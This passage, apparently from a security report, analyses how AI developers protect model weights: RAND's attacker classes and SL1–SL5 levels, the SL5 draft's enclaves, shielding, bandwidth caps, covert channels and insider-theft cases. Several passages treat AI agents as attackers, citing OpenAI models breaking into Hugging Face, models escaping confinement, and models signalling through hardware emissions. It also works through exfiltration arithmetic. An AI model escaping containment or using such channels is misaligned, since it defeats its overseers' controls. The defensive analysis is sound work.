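RAND (2024) described attackers for AI companies to defend against, much as the NRC had for nuclear plants, but it gave a range and left each company to choose. It sorts operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. The table summarizes the definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later adopted for algorithmic insights.

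| Class | People | Time | Budget | Advantages at the start | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited security expertise | Days | $1,000 | None | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies |
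| OC3, insiders | An insider with far less expertise and money | Not specified | Not specified | Access to sensitive resources | Disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few operations a leading state cares about most |

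The figures are rough upper limits on a continuum, and each class has all the abilities of the classes below it. The classes are not evenly spaced. An OC5 operation has a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation and twenty times the labour, even if "years" means only two. Defences that only just stop OC4 may therefore be far too weak to stop OC5.

The same country can appear in both classes, because the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations. A developer worried about a particular government must therefore consider how badly that government wants the model, as well as how skilled its hackers are.

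### How RAND judged what each class can do

RAND calls its 38 ways to steal weights "attack vectors" and groups them into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code (4 vectors)
- compromising existing credentials (4)
- undermining the access-control system (4)
- bypassing the main security system (3)
- attacks specific to AI (5)
- unusual access to data or networks, such as eavesdropping (3)
- unauthorised physical access (7)
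- supply chain attacks (3)
- human intelligence, such as bribing an employee or placing a job candidate (5)

The researchers listed a vector if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public. Insiders can use vectors in many of the categories, so the five under human intelligence do not cover the whole insider threat.

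Experts then estimated how feasible each vector was for each class, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They commented on draft scores and debated them at workshops. The final scores reflect the "center of mass" of opinion, not a calculated average. The researchers disregarded claims that known attacks had already disproved. For example, according to a summary by RAND (2024), an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state would have more than an 80% chance.

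The experts assumed that each operation targeted an average technology company with only basic security, plus any specific defence the attack was meant to defeat. Their scores therefore don't measure how well an SL3 or SL4 environment would hold up. Each score also covers only a single attempt. If ten independent attackers each had a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Success means only a step towards the weights, which may lie behind several other defences.

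RAND assigned each measure against a given vector to the lowest security level whose matching attacker scores above 1 on that vector. For eight vectors, only OC4 or OC5 attackers score above 1, so a company defending only against criminals could leave out measures against those vectors. RAND adjusted the results with further advice from experts, partly because some measures work only in combination.

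The scores are more reliable for some attackers than for others. Experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking and the three weaker classes of attacker, but much less about physical intrusion, human intelligence operations and states. Only two of the 32 people interviewed specialized in insider threats. The experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant risk, which supports taking the threat seriously but doesn't make each score precise.

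The estimates may also be too low for states. RAND notes that states can reuse tools they have already paid for, so their next attack costs less than developing one from scratch. Many of the national security experts said that most of the major state operations they knew of had never become public.

### What SL1 to SL5 claim to stop

Each security level corresponds to the attacker class with the same number. The claims become more cautious towards the top:

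- SL1 "can likely thwart" amateurs. It relies on modern commercial products, sensible passwords and basic access controls.
- SL2 can likely stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals. It applies good industry practice throughout the company, so that no neglected system offers an easy way in.
- SL3 can likely stop criminal syndicates and insiders. It reduces the number of ways to reach the weights and assumes that an attacker may already have some access.
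- SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups. At critical points it relies on purpose-built hardware, because it no longer trusts software or general-purpose machines.
- SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Except for copies in production use, the weights stay on a completely isolated network.

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. SL3 also requires two independent security layers, SL4 requires four and SL5 eight. Independence is essential, and insiders can undermine it. If one administrator can switch off all eight layers, they protect against that administrator no better than a single layer would.

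A company also cannot make up for a weakness in one category by spending more on another. RAND gives the example of a second, less secure copy of the weights, which a thief can take however well the company guards the original. An environment is therefore only as secure as its least protected route to the weights, and a developer that meets nearly all the SL4 measures may still be unable to stop an SL3 attacker.

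### Where insiders enter the scale

SL3 is the first level that covers insiders. RAND groups them with organised criminals because strong protection against either needs a similar investment, though it says the measures overlap only partly. The SL3 benchmark combines both sets of measures, so a company that installs only those against criminals has not reached SL3, even if its hacking defences are excellent.

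The insider in OC3 may be senior, such as a leading member of the research team, but doesn't have a state's resources. A foreign intelligence service that bribes that researcher belongs in OC4 or OC5. The company may find it hard to tell the two apart, because the researcher has the same badge and login either way. Background checks may not help, since a state can prepare a candidate to pass them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that such operatives are hard to detect even at the fourth level of their own scale, where the aim is instead to limit how much any one of them can reach.

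That scale covers algorithmic insights and lists 44 attack vectors. Experts rated several of these, including risks from former employees, as feasible even for amateurs, because they exploit the defender's mistakes and need little technical skill. A company may choose a different level for each asset, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. Level 2 isn't designed to protect those insights against a determined insider, so the company should choose it openly and not assume that strong protection for the weights extends to everything else.

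### The SL3 standard and the SL5 draft

The 2024 benchmarks were guidelines for security teams, and RAND said they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Two later documents give more detailed requirements, one for SL3 and one for SL5.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) proposes 262 security controls against organised cybercrime and insiders. They address 31 attack vectors that the paper considers highly feasible, and it estimates that a company could introduce the controls step by step within six to 12 months. If that estimate is right, SL3 is close enough to current practice for a legislature or a customer to demand it without requiring new technology.

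The SL5 draft, published in March 2026, is less complete. It concentrates on requirements that take years to meet, such as secure buildings and specialised chips, and Thiergart and colleagues expect to add many other controls later. They adopt the OC5 attacker, which is equivalent to about 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Their main case is a laboratory close to automating AI research, where a stolen model could help a rival build the next one.

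The draft also covers more than RAND's original 2024 scale, which dealt only with the theft, copying or imitation of weights. Thiergart and colleagues add research, software, and the data that enters and leaves the models, and want to prevent tampering and disruption as well as theft. The draft's scope therefore includes an insider who quietly corrupts a training run without copying anything.

Both documents are proposals without legal force, but they could gain some indirectly because both build on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* points out that US procurement rules already require some contractors to use that catalogue, and that a new NIST draft on AI data centres, though voluntary, may also end up in contracts. Until then, a developer is obliged to provide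 SL3 or SL5 protection only if it has promised to do so.

### What a company's promise has to specify

Such a promise would most likely appear in the companies' own safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI each published one in 2023 and have since revised it. RAND described frameworks of this kind as matching a model's capabilities and risks to safety requirements, with levels that often depend on which attackers the model must withstand. As of 2024, the frameworks did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures to stop those attackers.

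People from leading AI companies helped write the SL5 draft. Its acknowledgements list OpenAI's head of security, a former head of security at Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's deputy head of security. But Thiergart and colleagues add that being listed doesn't mean a person endorses everything in the draft, and it doesn't commit their employer. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology's page about the group behind the draft, states that current best practice at frontier AI organisations does not reach SL5.

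Exclusions can considerably change what a framework promises. A framework might cover "insiders" but exclude those who are "sophisticated" or work for a state. Excluding insiders who work for a state is consistent with SL3, because state operations belong to a higher class. Excluding sophisticated insiders may not be, since SL3 is supposed to stop even a senior researcher acting alone. It also matters whether "sophisticated" refers to skill or access, because an engineer with modest hacking skills and permanent access to the weights may be more dangerous than an expert with no digital or physical access. If the company excludes everyone with permanent access, it excludes the people SL3 was meant to address.

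A useful commitment would specify which employees it covers, what access they start with, whether they have outside help, and what counts as failure. Otherwise a later revision could narrow the set of attackers while keeping the same level number, and few readers would notice.

### A test range that holds no weights

Cedar's test range shows how a scale built around weight theft can mislead. The range is a network of practice machines on which a highly capable agent looks for security flaws and exploits them. Alder keeps the weights on its own servers, and the agent works on Cedar's machines through a remote connection. No attacker could steal the weights from the range, because they are not there, so Cedar might conclude using this scale that SL1 is enough.

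The range is still dangerous, because the agent could leave it and break into a third party's server, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face. This danger falls outside the scale's scope. RAND considered five settings in which a model needs protection: training, research, internal use, public access over the internet and use on another organisation's premises. An evaluation vendor's range must instead protect everyone outside it. Vendors almost certainly know about the scale, since the chief executive of one of them co-wrote the 2024 report, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*.

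Cedar can still use the attacker classes if it treats the agent as the attacker. If Cedar runs 100 copies of the agent for a week, and each does about as much work as one security professional, together they do 100 person-weeks of work. An OC2 attacker has one person for several weeks, while the ten professionals of OC3 would need ten weeks to do as much. This puts the agent roughly near OC3, though the comparison is imprecise because the copies may repeat one another's mistakes.

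However, the agent starts from a better position than an OC3 attacker. OC3 criminals begin with no access, and OC3 insiders have access but far fewer resources. The agent can do as much work as a criminal team, and Cedar has to place it inside the boundary for the test to work. Cedar should therefore prepare for an attacker stronger than either kind in OC3.

Official guidance has begun to treat AI systems in this way. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes voluntary practices that NIST and two US security agencies published in October 2026 for organisations that train or test agents. The practices cover "control incidents", which differ from ordinary cybersecurity incidents in that the AI system is the source rather than the target. Operators should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently.

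The definition covers only actions that nobody instructed the agent to take. If an outsider hides instructions in a file that the agent reads, or a Cedar employee tells it to attack a competitor, the agencies don't treat the agent as the primary cause. Cedar has to plan for those people too. It might define the threat as 100 copies of a skilled agent working together for a week, with one engineer who helps them knowingly or by mistake. Any unauthorised contact with a machine outside the range would count as failure.

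Cedar can choose among the SL3 and SL4 measures with that attacker in mind. Encrypting stored weights does not help a range that stores no weights, but strict limits on permissions and constant monitoring remain useful. A cap on outgoing data that would prevent the theft of a terabyte might not prevent an intrusion, which may need only a few short messages. RAND advises readers to adapt their security where the threat they face differs from the nearest class.

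### Whether SL5 is attainable

Some of the experts RAND consulted thought SL3 would stop everyone, while others thought no system could ever be a significant hurdle for an OC5 operation. The sceptics have a good case, because a model that people use has to be decrypted somewhere, and a thousand specialists with years to work need to find only one oversight. In its 2024 report, RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" and expected companies to need help from the national security community. A standard that no one can meet may also do harm, if a company installs a weaker substitute and tells the public that it has SL5.

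SL5 could also slow research badly. The experts argued most about measures at SL4 and SL5 that would reduce productivity and collaboration. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a large cut was unnecessary or impossible. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the SL5 draft's limits on data leaving a weight enclave might rule out training one model across several sites.

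In response to concerns about productivity, RAND argues that most researchers need to use a model but don't need to be able to copy it. A restricted interface can let them run experiments without access to the weights, so limiting the number of people with access interferes less with research. This seems right for routine work, but less so for research that examines or changes the weights directly.

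Thiergart and colleagues' answer is mainly about timing. They want companies to start on the slow parts of SL5 now, without yet working under it, so that a laboratory could switch to it within six months of deciding to. They also expect the most valuable models to be worth more for internal research than for serving customers, so companies would lose less by disconnecting them from the internet. But they leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who also co-wrote the 2024 report, proposes a national effort to reach SL5. This would move some of the burden to the state, much as the NRC left defending against hijacked aircraft to others.

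The strongest new evidence against the sceptics is RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), which argues that SL5 facilities for running trained models are possible now with proven technologies. They would be considerably less convenient to use, with limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. The report recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and proposes detailed design and prototypes as the next step. Its claim is therefore an engineering judgement that no OC5 attacker has yet tested.

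It also answers only part of the objection. A finished model can run on fixed software, but researchers building the next one change their code every day. SL5 now looks plausible for running some models and much less so for ordinary research. A company could reasonably begin the long construction work while claiming only the security level it has tested. Many of the same measures would help against OC4 and against insiders, so the work could still be useful even if a sufficiently determined state could get in.

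## Building a boundary that stops covert exfiltration

Thiergart and colleagues arrange the SL5 draft's protections as nested boundaries, so an insider who gets past one still has to get past the next. Weight enclaves sit inside the air-gapped network, and shielded rooms enclose both.

### The weight enclave

Only systems that train the model, run it, fine-tune it or examine its internal workings need direct access to its weights. Everything else, including less dangerous models, stays outside the enclave. Each enclave must fit within a single facility. A company may have several enclaves, but it may not connect them directly by network.

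Machines in the enclave run only programs that have been tested and then cryptographically signed. The signature lets the machine check that nobody has altered the program since it was signed. Thiergart and colleagues also prohibit interactive coding in the enclave, so a researcher can't type in a few lines and run them at once. To try a new way of examining the model, the researcher has to write a program elsewhere, submit it for testing and wait for the signature.

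Even if every outer boundary has failed, these rules stop an insider with a valid login from using a short program to copy the weights. They also restrict a model that writes its own code, because its experiments run in confined environments outside the enclave. They don't stop a harmful program that passes review, and the reviewer may be the insider. In effect, the company no longer has to trust every researcher, but it has to place much more trust in the few people who approve code.

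Approved operations that are harmless alone can also leak data in combination. Current accelerators, the chips that do a model's calculations, have no mechanism to prevent this. Thiergart and colleagues suggest two remedies. The chip could check that operations run in an approved order, or engineers could merge operations into larger units and verify that these leak nothing, alone or in combination. It is still uncertain whether either remedy is practical for ordinary training and research.

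The accelerators form a smaller boundary inside the enclave. If a server's main processor can read an accelerator's memory, whoever controls the server can copy the weights. Under the draft, the weights reach the accelerator encrypted. The accelerator blocks the server from reading its memory before it decrypts them, and encrypts its results before restoring access. An administrator with full control of the server would see only encrypted data. A thief could still attack the chip itself, because it has to hold the weights unencrypted while it calculates. The draft therefore also calls for tamper detection that may erase the data.

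According to Thiergart and colleagues, current commercial accelerators lack protections that the enclave design requires. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely partly on the server's main processor for their memory protection, and commercial designs don't aim to resist physical attack. Chip makers need years to add such features because they have to design them into the silicon. A company that builds an enclave before then will have to trust its servers and administrators more than the design intends.

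### The air-gapped network around it

Most researchers would work in the wider SL5 network surrounding the enclaves, where they could try out code without the full review that an enclave requires. Because of the air gap, a model that escaped its confined environment would still have no route to the internet, which the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face needed.

Data still has to come in, and it arrives in a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Software there screens it for malicious content, including text written to manipulate a model, and people review some or all of what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that no available method reliably detects malicious content from a skilled attacker. An outsider might therefore get instructions to a model inside, but the model would need another path to send anything back.

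The network may include offices and data centres in different cities, joined by encrypted links. Each link passes through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's product doesn't expose the traffic. The air gap is therefore not absolute, because it depends on encryption between sites.

### Rooms built to the intelligence standard

The physical boundary follows Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the US standard for sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the rooms where officials handle especially sensitive intelligence. The detailed rules are in *IC Tech Specs for Const and Mgmt of SCIFs*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued in 2020.

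Every machine with a network path to protected information must be in a secure room. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous, soundproofed barrier, generally without windows. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors that prevents anyone from slipping in behind them. Thiergart and colleagues ban wireless devices, cameras and microphones inside. If the network protections fail, the room still makes it harder to photograph a screen, record a conversation or carry equipment in and out.

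The room also blocks signals from the equipment. Computers emit radio waves, and their power use varies with the work they do, so someone with a sensitive receiver may be able to reconstruct some of what they process. The draft requires radio shielding and filtered power for the rooms, and a second layer of shielding around the racks that process protected models. The rack shielding should weaken signals by 100 decibels, to a ten-billionth of their power, at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz.

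One reason to shield the racks is that an advanced model might send a message by varying its hardware's emissions. This would be a covert channel like the one in Lampson's example, except that a radio receiver would pick up the message instead of a program. Shielding works even on radio channels nobody has discovered yet.

The SL5 draft is stricter than the intelligence standard on radio shielding, which ODNI requires only when a specialist finds that a room needs it. But the draft is weaker on certification, because an AI company's own security chief or site security manager would certify an SL5 room, while a government official accredits an intelligence facility. Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance. A company that has spent heavily on a building has an interest in passing it, so an outside inspector's approval would be more convincing.

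### How long a bandwidth cap protects the weights

A model in an enclave is useless unless some of its output can leave. The draft therefore limits how fast data can leave, using hardware so that compromised software can't raise the limit. The minimum time to copy the weights through the capped connection is:

t = S / B

Here S is the size of the weights in bits and B is the cap in bits per second. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so copying it at 1 megabit (10⁶ bits) per second takes 8 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 93 days. At 100 kilobits per second, it takes about 926 days.

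A thief can shorten these times by compressing the weights, for example by storing each number less precisely, though this may make the stolen model somewhat worse. Fourfold compression cuts the times to 23 and 231 days. The table also shows how much text the model could send out legitimately, assuming about four bytes per token.

| Cap | Time to copy 1 terabyte | With fourfold compression | Maximum legitimate output per day |
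|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days | 10.8 gigabytes (2.7 billion tokens) |
| 100 kilobits per second | 926 days | 231 days | 1.1 gigabytes (270 million tokens) |
| 21 kilobits per second | 12 years | 3 years | 0.23 gigabytes (57 million tokens) |

The last row shows the cap a company must set if it wants even a compressed copy to take three years to exfiltrate, which is about 21 kilobits per second.

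Against an OC5 attacker, who can work for years, a 93-day delay gives little protection by itself. The company has to compare the copying time with how long the model will remain worth stealing and how quickly someone would notice the leak. Monitoring helps because a thief who wants to stay hidden can't use the whole connection. If the operator would notice any leak larger than a tenth of the traffic, stealing a compressed copy at the 1-megabit cap takes 231 days instead of 23. Thiergart and colleagues want the cap to hold even if monitoring fails.

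The company also has to count every copy of the weights. If three enclaves hold the same model and each has its own 1-megabit connection, a thief can take a third of the weights from each and finish in 31 days without compression. The limit should therefore apply to the combined data leaving all the enclaves.

A cap can block a lot of useful output. Suppose Alder runs 10,000 copies of an agent in an enclave, and each writes 50 tokens per second. Together they produce about 16 megabits per second, 16 times what the 1-megabit cap allows. Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the data that has to leave the enclave. Alder could discard the model's intermediate reasoning, send out only combined results, or move the systems that need the most data into the enclave. The model could also write only a plan for an experiment, which a less capable model outside would carry out. If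 Alder moves more systems into the enclave, it has to test and sign all their software.

Under the draft, a company can rely on the cap only if the weights are substantially larger than the outputs that need to leave. Otherwise it has to use other controls. If researchers need 100 gigabytes of output a day, any cap that allows it also lets a terabyte of weights out in ten days. Even a strict cap gives a small model little protection. At 1 megabit per second, a 10-gigabyte model could leave in about 22 hours, so a company that makes a small, cheap version of its best model shouldn't rely on the cap to protect it. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet set specific thresholds.

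The cap also doesn't prevent imitation. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) describes distillation attacks, in which someone collects many of a model's answers and trains another model to copy them. The answers are ordinary output, and their total size doesn't depend on the size of the weights.

A portable drive gets around the cap. A terabyte drive fits in a pocket, and someone who carries it out of the building in ten minutes has moved the data at an average of 13 gigabits per second, about 13,000 times the cap of 1 megabit per second. The draft requires encrypted physical media for any legitimate transfer that exceeds the cap, so drives can't be banned altogether, and some people will have permission to carry the weights. Encryption makes a stolen drive useless without its key, but the key is far smaller than the weights and much easier to leak.

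### Covert channels and small secrets

The US Department of Defense addressed slow leaks of small secrets in its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book, which rated how well computer systems protected sensitive information. It first appeared in August 1983, according to the National Computer Security Center's *The Rainbow Books*. Lampson had doubted that anyone could find every covert channel. For the higher ratings, developers had to search their systems for these channels and measure or estimate the maximum rate at which each could leak information. The Orange Book allowed some known channels to stay open.

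Its section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* counts storage channels as covert, which Lampson did not, along with timing channels, which carry a message in the system's response times. It gives three thresholds:

- A channel faster than 100 bits per second is "high". Many terminals ran at about this speed, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak data as fast as a common device displayed it.
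- A channel slower than 1 bit per second is acceptable in most settings, because such channels are often deeply embedded in a system's design and expensive to slow down.
- Where possible, the system should be able to record the use of any channel that may exceed 1 bit every ten seconds.

The guideline recommends recording a channel's use as a compromise. Closing the channel may slow the system for everyone, but a record lets an administrator detect a serious leak and respond without affecting legitimate users.

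None of the thresholds depends on what the channel might leak. The same formula shows why this matters for AI, where one secret may be a terabyte long and another, such as an encryption key, only 256 bits.

| Rate of the channel | Time to leak 1 terabyte | Time to leak a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | 2,500 years | 2.6 seconds |
| 1 bit per second | 250,000 years | 4.3 minutes |
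| 1 bit every ten seconds | 2.5 million years | 43 minutes |

A covert channel whose bandwidth the Orange Book calls "high" is still too slow to threaten the model weights, but even a channel slow enough for it to accept can leak an encryption key within minutes. The key is all an accomplice needs if they already have an encrypted drive. A company therefore has to set a limit for each channel based on the smallest secret that channel could reach, rather than choose one safe rate for the whole environment.

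It is better to protect keys by keeping them away from any program that might leak them. Thiergart and colleagues place the accelerator's keys in a separate secure component that the server can't read. They also suggest splitting the secrets used for sensitive operations, so that no one person holds a whole secret. Changing keys regularly helps only with copies made after the change, since the old key still opens the old drive. Short algorithmic insights are harder to protect this way because researchers need to read them.

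Measuring covert channels is probably much harder in an AI data centre than in a 1980s computer. Thousands of chips share power, cooling and network equipment, and several slow channels may add up to a fast one. Alder could still follow the Orange Book's approach and require Birch to list every known channel in the cluster and estimate the rate of each. Alder would then know which leaks it was accepting, although the list wouldn't prove that no other channels exist.

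### Construction by a builder that may be hostile

All these calculations assume that the capped connection is the only way out. A dishonest builder could install another connection, and researchers might then work for years in a room that everyone believes is sealed. Intelligence agencies have long faced this problem, so ODNI applies security rules before construction begins.

Before anyone awards the building contract, a site security manager must write a construction security plan, and the official who will accredit the facility must approve it. The plan includes rules on who may enter the site and how the builder handles construction drawings. Security measures can include identity checks, random searches and vehicle inspections. The manager inspects the work periodically and has three business days to report any departure from the plan. ODNI prefers US companies that employ US citizens,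 but lawful permanent residents and some other protected individuals may do the work if additional safeguards are in place.

The rules for facilities abroad are stricter. Specially trained technicians watch workers without security clearance, starting no later than the installation of the main utilities. In the most dangerous countries, they start earlier if work begins on public areas next to the secure rooms. Only cleared US workers may do the finishing work, such as closing up and painting the walls. This makes sense because a device in a finished wall is much harder to find.

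Cleared US citizens may also buy some materials locally, if they choose them at random. For materials that nobody can inspect properly, they typically choose among at least three suppliers, without warning the suppliers or mentioning the secure facility, so that a supplier doesn't know which items to tamper with. ODNI warns against returning to the same shops, since hostile intelligence services could notice the pattern. If an escort loses sight of a shipment of these materials, the builder can't use them in the facility.

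The overseas rules seem a better model than the domestic ones for protecting an AI data centre against an OC5 attacker, even if the centre is in the United States. Applying them to a whole campus would be expensive because it is far larger than a few secure offices. Alder might apply the strictest measures only to the enclave rooms, the shielding, and every cable route and duct that crosses the boundary.

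The *SL5 Control Catalog* makes distrust of construction firms optional, and a company with good reason to trust its builder could save money by leaving it out. But making it optional is hard to reconcile with an attacker who has years to prepare and could place someone in the building crew before any weights arrive. A company that aims for SL5 should probably select the option before it signs a construction contract, because opening finished walls to inspect them costs far more than watching them being built.

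Alder should also be careful about claims that a product already complies. ODNI warns that manufacturers' claims to sell compliant ready-made rooms "may not be accurate". Contracts should state which version of the standard applies, because a later memorandum, *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec*, modified Chapter 13 of the 2020 specification.

Thiergart and colleagues require companies to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to check that the security features work. Sampling can find a fault that every chip shares, but it is likely to miss tampering that affects only a few. If someone has tampered with one accelerator in a thousand, a random sample of 50 has only about a 5% chance of including one. Their draft therefore also calls for physical inspection of critical hardware and for anti-tamper measures during manufacture.

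### What data-centre standards leave out

It probably wouldn't be enough for Alder to require Birch to follow an established data-centre standard, though this would be simpler. Two reviews show why. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) assesses how well widely used standards, including NIST's SP 800-53 and the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, suit a data centre that a single company uses to train frontier models. Guo and Tomlinson's analysis, which NIST published in July 2026 as draft SP 800-239, compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers.

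The Foundation for American Innovation found that the standards work well in the environments they were written for, but that AI training breaks some of their assumptions. Conventional defences focus on traffic entering or leaving a data centre. During training, enormous amounts of data move between chips inside it, and the chip networks have no points where security equipment could inspect that data. Monitoring tools that work in an office may not keep up. Guo and Tomlinson also think that the scale and speed of AI data centres make monitoring much harder. The case for a hard limit at the cluster's edge is stronger because an operator may not see a theft in progress inside it.

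Both reviews raise concerns about the systems that manage the servers. Each server typically has a small extra processor that lets administrators remotely restart it, change its settings and update its firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls hardware). Guo and Tomlinson point out that a malicious firmware change can survive reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disks, because firmware runs beneath the operating system. The Foundation for American Innovation adds that an attack on the management network could spread across the whole cluster, and recommends isolating that network and protecting it as one of the most sensitive. A rule about signed programs therefore isn't enough to protect an enclave if someone can change the firmware underneath them. To address this, the SL5 draft has accelerators reject firmware that their manufacturer hasn't signed, even if an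 attacker controls the server.

A checkpoint is a saved state of a model during training, from which engineers can resume after a failure. Guo and Tomlinson discuss checkpoints mainly as a way to recover. The Foundation for American Innovation emphasises that each one is also a portable copy of the model, and finds that existing standards don't protect checkpoints well enough. This second view matters more for containment, because if an engineer stores checkpoints outside the enclave for convenience, a thief can steal the model without breaching the enclave.

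The NIST draft covers only the computing environment. It leaves the building, site perimeter, power and cooling controls, supply chain and personnel to related work, although it describes supply-chain attacks as a threat. A builder who followed it alone would have no guidance on hostile construction workers or shielded rooms. The Foundation for American Innovation considers physical security and finds that current standards rarely recommend enough protection against signals that leak information, except in classified settings.

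Guo and Tomlinson come close to the SL5 draft on insiders and bandwidth. They count autonomous agents as insiders and mention that some high-security data centres can limit the rate of traffic through their gateways, though they don't suggest a figure. NIST may still revise their document, since public comments closed only on 25 September 2026.

Both reviews propose building on existing standards. The Foundation for American Innovation wants overlays, which are sets of additions and changes to an existing catalogue such as SP 800-53. Guo and Tomlinson plan to build on an overlay that NIST has already written for supercomputers. The SL5 draft is also an overlay, so a contract between Alder and Birch could cite the catalogue together with the draft's additions, though Alder would still have to fill the gaps in the draft.

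### Training across several sites

The rule that an enclave must fit within one facility conflicts with how some companies train models. They use several sites because a single site may not have enough power, cooling or space. Guo and Tomlinson give the example of Microsoft, which connects data centres in different places with dedicated fibre-optic cables so that they can train a model together in near real time.

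During such training, the sites have to keep exchanging updates to the model, which may be as large as the weights. Two sites that exchange one terabyte every hour need a connection of about 2.2 gigabits per second, or 2,200 times the 1-megabit-per-second cap. The same connection could carry a full copy of the weights out of an enclave in an hour. This training doesn't meet the draft's condition for the cap, because the necessary traffic is no smaller than the weights the cap protects.

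Thiergart and colleagues would require the company to move these updates between enclaves on encrypted drives. Training would then need very different methods and might not be feasible at all. One possibility, which they call speculative, is to train by reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards for its results) and carry updates between sites once a day. Exchanging updates less often would help, but each delivery would still give an insider a chance to steal a drive.

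They leave open whether a long-distance connection could ever be safe from a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. If it could, a company might treat two sites and the cable between them as one large enclave and apply the cap to the enclave as a whole. This would require changing the single-facility rule. Both sites would also need equally strong protection, because encryption would protect the updates from someone tapping the cable but not from an insider at either end.

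A company could also train across several sites and move the finished model into a single SL5 enclave. This would protect the model in later use, but the weights could already have been stolen from one of the less secure training sites. Developers are choosing sites for future data centres before anyone has settled the question. A developer that wants to keep the option of training at SL5 would be wise to secure enough land and power to train its most sensitive model in one place.

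## Limiting what insiders and accomplices can do

Technical barriers reduce the number of people a company must trust, but not to zero, because someone still has to approve the code that enters a weight enclave, carry the encrypted drives and let visitors in. Prosecutors in San Francisco have brought two cases against engineers accused of taking confidential information from AI companies. A jury convicted one engineer, and the other has pleaded not guilty. Neither is known to have taken model weights.

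### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 and wrote software for its AI data centres. He copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to trial evidence reported in San Jose Inside's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The pages covered Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one machine. A 2025 indictment cited more than 1,000 files, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* He used ordinary office tools and the access that came with his job.

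During the same period Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. Prosecutors said he told Google about neither. Google learned of some uploads only in December 2023, about a year and a half after the first. According to the charges reported by ABC News, he told an internal investigator that he had wanted evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. He resigned soon afterwards.

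In January 2026 the jury found him guilty of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August. He ruled that the evidence could not prove that Ding "knew or intended" at the time of the uploads to benefit the Chinese government, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. In September he sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison for the thefts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing. As the case stands, Ding is an employee with no proven help from a state, the sort of insider that SL3 is meant to stop.

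Blocking transfers from work machines to private accounts might have prevented the theft. An alert triggered by the volume of copying might have revealed it within weeks. A background check in 2019 probably would not have helped, because the outside roles began three years later.

Google could also have limited the loss by letting fewer people open the documents. Ding's lawyers argued that many of the documents were available to a wide range of employees and contractors, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The argument failed as a defence, but if it was accurate, many other people could have stolen those documents too.

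### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

In October 2026 prosecutors charged Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer since July 2025, with using a device to intercept conversations. The complaint, summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), alleges that OpenAI staff found a hidden recorder in an executive conference room on 30 September and concluded that it had been there for about two days. Alfozan had no authority to enter the room.

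The room had no camera at the time, but cameras elsewhere had shown him near it nearly a dozen times that month, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). OpenAI then installed a camera inside, which allegedly filmed him checking the hiding place on 5 October. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* adds that security staff found a similar recorder in his unattended bag that day.

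Prosecutors have since said, in a filing on 23 November, that the detained engineer's computer held dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI "throughout September 2026", many of them about possible trade secrets. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) reports the filing and his denial that he stole secrets for Saudi Arabia, his home country.

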